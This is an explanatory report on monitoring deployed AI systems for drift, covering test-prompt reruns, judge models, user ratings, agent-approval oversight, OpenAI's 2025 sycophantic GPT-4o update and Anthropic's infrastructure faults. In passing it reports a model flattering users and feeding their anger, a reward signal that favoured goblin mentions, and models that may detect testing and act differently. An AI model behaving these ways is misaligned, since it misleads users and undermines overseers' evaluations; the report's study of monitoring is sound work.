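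Experiments with real users would have to establish how best to announce an update. The closest evidence suggests avoiding vague messages. In the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, the notice about overconfidence, which came with feedback, mainly made participants less willing to accept advice. "The model has been updated" doesn't tell the doctor in the example what to do differently. A more useful notice would say that accuracy on clear scans has dropped from 100% to 84%, and that these scans now need checking. This would be a behaviour description for the new version, so the results of Cabrera and colleagues give some reason to expect it to help.

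### Trust after errors

Users who have seen a model fail may keep rejecting its outputs after an operator has repaired it. How much trust they lose seems to depend on the kind of error as well as the number. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) describes a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, those further from the answer a person would expect significantly reduced users' trust and made them less likely to continue using the chatbot.

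Distribution shift can produce this kind of error, as when a classifier labels a face as a vascular lesion. Users may conclude that the model is worthless, though it still works well on suitable photographs. If they stop using it, they also won't see when it improves. The chatbot experiment measured the loss of trust but not its recovery, so it can't show how long the loss lasts or what would reverse it.

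Even a user who keeps watching may take a long time to regain confidence. Suppose a doctor has seen 50 outputs since a scanner change, 20 of them wrong, and the operator then repairs the model so that it is right 95% of the time. If the doctor judges the model by its average over everything since the scanner change, that average reaches 90% only when

(30 + 0.95m) / (50 + m) ≥ 0.9,

where m is the number of outputs after the repair. The doctor would need to see 300 of them. This is the same problem that a running average causes for a monitor, and the remedy may be similar, namely a clear restart. A notice could give the date of the repair, its cause and the accuracy measured since then, so that the doctor can set the earlier errors aside.

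Such a notice would need supporting evidence. If one of 20 checked outputs is wrong, the model's true accuracy could easily be below 80%. A second failure soon after a reassuring message might harm trust more than the first did. Immediate feedback can also correct people's impressions, as it did for most participants in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment.

### Evidence from live use

Professionals sometimes notice in live use that a model has changed, as the Michigan nurses did with the sepsis alerts in 2020. Similarly, when Lai and colleagues ran a version of their model on a Reddit community to report toxic comments, the moderators asked them to shut it down because too many of the reports were false. Both models created extra work that people could see, whereas a model that began to miss sepsis or abuse would not. Both models also stopped running, so neither case shows whether users could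 have kept using a weakened model well if someone had told them where it failed.

Plenty of evidence from live use shows how clinicians respond to alerts about patients and drugs. Those alerts are meant to prompt a decision about treatment, whereas a shift warning is meant to make the clinician reconsider how far to trust another piece of software. The experiments on warnings, delegation rules and unfamiliar defendants tested participants online, outside normal professional work. The FAMOS study involved radiographers and doctors, but it was a simulation without shift warnings.

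Studies therefore haven't tested how passing an operator's alarm on to professionals affects their decisions. A hospital could test this when a monitor detects a harmful shift that isn't serious enough to switch the model off. It could send a specific notice to some randomly chosen wards a few weeks before the others, then compare how many wrong outputs staff in each group caught and how many right ones they rejected. The delay would need ethical approval, because the hospital would be withholding information about a known weakness from some staff.

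## Language models and agents

A sepsis model has one task, and a hospital eventually finds out which patients had sepsis. A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt, and the same model may draft a letter, explain a contract and answer a medical question. This makes every part of the earlier definition of risk, R_P(f) = E_P[L(f(x), y)], uncertain:

- The source distribution P is unclear. Developers test a language model on collections of prompts, but these are not a sample of what people will later ask.
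- The label y and the loss L are hard to define. Many requests have no single right answer, and a long answer may contain one false sentence.
- The output f(x) varies. The software usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday although nothing has changed.
- The model f may change. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its model GPT-4o in about a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

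There are also two kinds of operator. The provider, such as OpenAI, runs the model, while a company that builds a product on it sees only its own customers' requests. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before they went live.

### Rerunning fixed test prompts

The closest substitute for an error rate is a set of test prompts that the operator runs again and again:

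1. The operator collects prompts that resemble real use and have answers someone can check.
2. It runs each prompt several times and records the share of good answers.
3. It repeats the test on a schedule, and after every known change, with the same settings.
4. It investigates if the share falls by more than chance would explain.

Testing each version of a model on the same prompts removes the noise that comes from drawing different ones. Suppose a model always gets 70% of prompts right, always gets 10% wrong and is right half the time on the other 20%, so its accuracy is 80%. An update lowers its accuracy on that last group to 35%, and overall accuracy falls to 77%. An operator who draws new prompts each time needs about 2,900 answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. With fixed prompts, only the last group adds random variation, and about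 830 answers per version are enough.

The method finds only failures someone thought to test for. The prompts can become outdated as people find new uses for the model, and they can end up in its training data. Some models can detect that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. If a test runs on different servers or settings from those customers use, it can pass while customers get bad answers.

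### Another model as judge

When answers vary too much to check against an answer key, an operator can have another model grade them. The grading model receives the prompt, the answer and a list of criteria, and the operator tracks the average grade.

A judge model's mistakes can hide a decline in answer quality. Suppose 5% of answers are bad, and the judge flags 80% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones. It flags 13.5% of all answers. If the share of bad answers doubles to 10%, it flags 17%, an increase of only about a quarter. The operator can correct the estimate with a few true labels, as in the prediction-powered monitoring of Zhang and colleagues. The operator should also keep the judge's version fixed, because an update to the judge can change the grades even if the monitored model stays the same.

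Using several language models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues had three models decide which of 1,339 reported AI incidents involved over-reliance, and required all three to agree. One of the researchers then validated the ratings. Requiring agreement reduces false positives but can't remove errors that the models share, and two of the three were OpenAI models, which may make similar mistakes.

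Automatic graders can also reward features that nobody intended them to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal, a score that a model learns to raise during training. OpenAI designed this one to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same tasks that did not.

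### User feedback and usage analysis

Many chatbots let people mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a provider can compare these ratings between versions. The ratings cover real requests, including kinds that the provider didn't think to test. But the people who rate answers may differ from those who don't. Ratings also measure satisfaction better than accuracy, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to mark it down.

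Providers can also study how people use a model without letting staff read individual conversations. In one common design, a model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. These groups can reveal a new use that needs its own tests, but they don't show whether the model's answers are right.

Hiding small groups protects privacy but can hide rare failures. If the minimum group size is 1,000 conversations, a fault that affects 300 conversations about one medicine may never appear. Rao and colleagues quote the developers of one such tool, Clio, who call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, because the times and details of someone's activity can still identify them.

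Comparing groups of responses can help locate a cause. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

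| Check | Result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed prompts | Generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | People seemed to like the update | The measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive trial |

The problem came partly from the update's training, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

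The training and the trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of evidence. If people like flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a trial that counts ratings makes the change look like a success. A larger trial would have led to the same wrong conclusion with more certainty. The experts' impressions were valuable because they came from a different source.

OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, two days after completing the release. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

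OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would block releases over problems with deception, personality or hallucination (false statements presented as fact), even when trials looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it promised to explain even subtle changes in future.

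### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

A language model's answers can also get worse when nobody has changed the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models:

| Fault | Effect | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some short requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | From 4 September |
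| Corrupted output | Servers sometimes produced unsuitable text, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler error | The step that selects likely next words sometimes dropped the likeliest one | Late August | 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it much more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests.

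User feedback is a weak signal of a fault this rare. Suppose people give a thumbs-down to 2% of normal answers and 20% of faulty ones. If 0.8% of answers are faulty, the overall thumbs-down rate rises from 2% to only 2.14%. If 16% are faulty, it rises to 4.9%, which is much easier to notice.

The fault also affected people unevenly, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. Some people got a series of poor answers while others got none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's platform, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a company that monitored only its own product there would probably have seen nothing unusual.

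Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation until late in the month. Privacy controls made the investigation harder by limiting engineers' access to the conversations with the faults. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

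The compiler error was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it. Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem, and this exposed the deeper compiler error.

The company developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also said it would continuously test quality on the systems that serve customers, and build tools to investigate complaints without sacrificing privacy. Continuous testing addresses the routing fault most directly, because a test on a correctly configured server could not have found it.

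### Similar reports from 2026

Both companies published comparable accounts in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays. Notices reminded people that they could change the setting, but most kept the default. The company restored the old default on 7 April.
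- On 26 March, it introduced a fault that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until a repair on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

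Anthropic employees missed the problems partly because they used different versions of the software than the public did, according to InfoQ (2026). An unrelated change also hid the second fault in most sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version, to run broad tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually.

ChatGPT's increasing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" illustrates a slower kind of drift. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. Complaints about an overfamiliar tone had prompted a search for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words a few times asked for them to be included. The increase didn't seem alarming until mentions rose again with GPT-5.4.

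The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its programming tool needed an instruction to suppress the habit.

The goblin habit is mostly harmless, but a more serious one, such as understating risks, could spread in the same way. A provider that compares each version only with the previous one may miss how much small changes add up, so it also needs to compare each version with a fixed older one.

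All these accounts come from the companies themselves and concern problems that people had noticed, so they can't show how often a provider's own tests catch a fault first, or how many faults nobody notices.

### Confidence in words

Chatbots usually show no confidence score beside an answer, so users have to judge it by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers and colleagues, compares a model's internal confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. The difference is the calibration gap. If a model gives its answer a 60% probability of being right and readers give it 85%, the gap is 25 percentage points. The discrimination gap is how much worse readers are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

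Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. Unlike a general warning, this wording varies by answer, so it can help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. But it can be only as reliable as the model's internal confidence, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive models.

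Two studies by Kim and colleagues, from 2024 and 2025, tested other cues. In the first, which covered medical questions, people relied less on wrong answers that expressed uncertainty, for example with "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the phrasing, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) reports. In the second, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

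Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that noticeable inconsistencies in an answer also reduced reliance on wrong answers. They suggest that sources help because they make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete. People who saw explanations asked fewer follow-up questions. Similarly, explanations in the maze experiments reduced over-reliance only when they made an answer easier to check. However, a source helps only if it exists and supports the claim, and language models sometimes invent references.

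### How often models guess

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess instead. What it calls the "hallucination rate" is the share of questions the model couldn't answer correctly on which it guessed. In a simple version without partly correct answers,

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

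The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and declined questions combined, not of all answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first has a rate of 60%, so it gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, and 71% of the answers it gives are right. The second has a rate of 5%, so it gives two wrong answers and declines 38 questions, and 97% of the answers it gives are right. Users can reasonably trust an answer from the second model more, although both models answer the same number of questions correctly. The test covers questions of fact, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that a model will express uncertainty about a contract or a piece of code.

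### Checking a chatbot's answer

To avoid an error, a user usually has to doubt the answer, check it, find the mistake and act on it. Suppose a user doubts half of a chatbot's wrong answers, checks half of those, finds the mistake in 80% of the checks and acts on 90% of the mistakes found. That user avoids 18% of the errors. A warning that raised the share of wrong answers doubted to 70% and changed nothing else would increase that to 25%. A link that instead raised the share of doubted answers checked to 90% would increase it to 32%.

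Research has mostly measured reliance, the last step in this sequence. Nearly all of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate measured it, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed results. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

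Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, as in experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. But no study compared error-prone topics with safer ones within one experiment, so it is unclear whether people check more carefully where errors are more likely.

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot. Half also saw source labels and a short message that recommended checking the answer. They reported a stronger intention to check (4.72 versus 4.41 on a seven-point scale) and rated the chatbot slightly less trustworthy.

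The behavioural evidence is weaker. Of those who saw the labels and message, 42% opened the optional source information, compared with 27% of the others. This difference was not significant after statistical adjustment (p = 0.07). The labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", and led to no real evidence. The study shows that a small design change can make people more inclined to check, but it does not show that they would find more errors.

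An accurate model also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources. A provider that tested only the models would have missed this.

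Reliance is even harder to assess in writing tasks, because people can borrow from a suggestion without accepting all of it. Welzel and Vincent asked 47 people to write about a short story and measured how closely their texts resembled an AI's suggestion in wording, structure and sentiment. People who saw a complete answer adopted more of it. The suggestions contained no factual errors, so the similarity is evidence that the AI influenced people's writing but not that they relied on it too much.

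### Approving an agent's actions

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages. Users therefore oversee a whole task rather than judge one answer at a time. They may approve each action beforehand, watch and interrupt when something looks wrong, or review the finished work.

Approving an agent's every action soon becomes like answering alarms that are nearly all false. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request is harmful, a user who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time. Asking only about actions that are costly or hard to reverse would make each request more likely to matter, though the agent might then make a mistake in an action that seemed minor. Requiring users to deliberate, such as by pausing before they approve, is also easier to justify for a few serious actions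 than for 200 routine ones.

Software can record how often people approve an agent's actions or interrupt it, but these figures, like an agreement rate, don't measure whether people made the right decisions. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed actions are harmful. One user rejects exactly those five, and another rejects five at random. Both approve 95% of the actions, but the second user will usually stop none of the harmful ones.

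More frequent approval can also reflect either carelessness or experience, like the rising agreement in the FAMOS study. If a user also interrupts more often, they may have switched from checking each step to watching the whole task. An interruption can mean that the user caught an error, changed their mind or grew impatient with a correct but slow step. To measure appropriate reliance, an operator would need experts to judge a random sample of approved, rejected and interrupted actions without knowing the user's decisions.

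Agents' logs can reveal changes in behaviour without labels. During the Claude Code problems of 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls (the commands through which an agent acts) and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. InfoQ notes that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's later account, although it did not confirm every claim. As with other kinds of drift, the operator still has to check the results, because an agent that reads fewer files may have become either careless or more efficient.

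### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing only the result saves time, but a long task gives an agent many chances to make mistakes. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being correct and nothing corrects the errors, the whole task succeeds 61% of the time. Agents often correct their own mistakes, so the real figure may be much higher. The reviewer has to find any errors that remain, perhaps in work that would have taken a person days to produce.

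Suppose a firm orders its developers to use AI to double their output. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer double, and the share that the firm later reverts does not rise.

A constant reversion rate after output doubled would count against the fear that doubling output must bring a surge in obviously bad code. But the number of reversions would still double. If the firm reverted 3 of every 100 changes before, it now reverts 6 of every 200. The order to double output may also have led developers to split their work into smaller requests.

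A reversion requires someone to notice a serious problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo it. The measure can miss undiscovered security flaws, faults that developers fixed with a later change, and code that works but is hard to maintain.

A stable reversion rate does not show that developers relied on AI appropriately. They may have caught its errors in review, or the AI may have made so few errors that careless review did little harm. Reviewers who rejected many good changes could also produce the same rate. A firm could tell these cases apart by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of accepted and rejected changes, and recording how many faulty changes the first reviewer accepted and how many sound ones they rejected.
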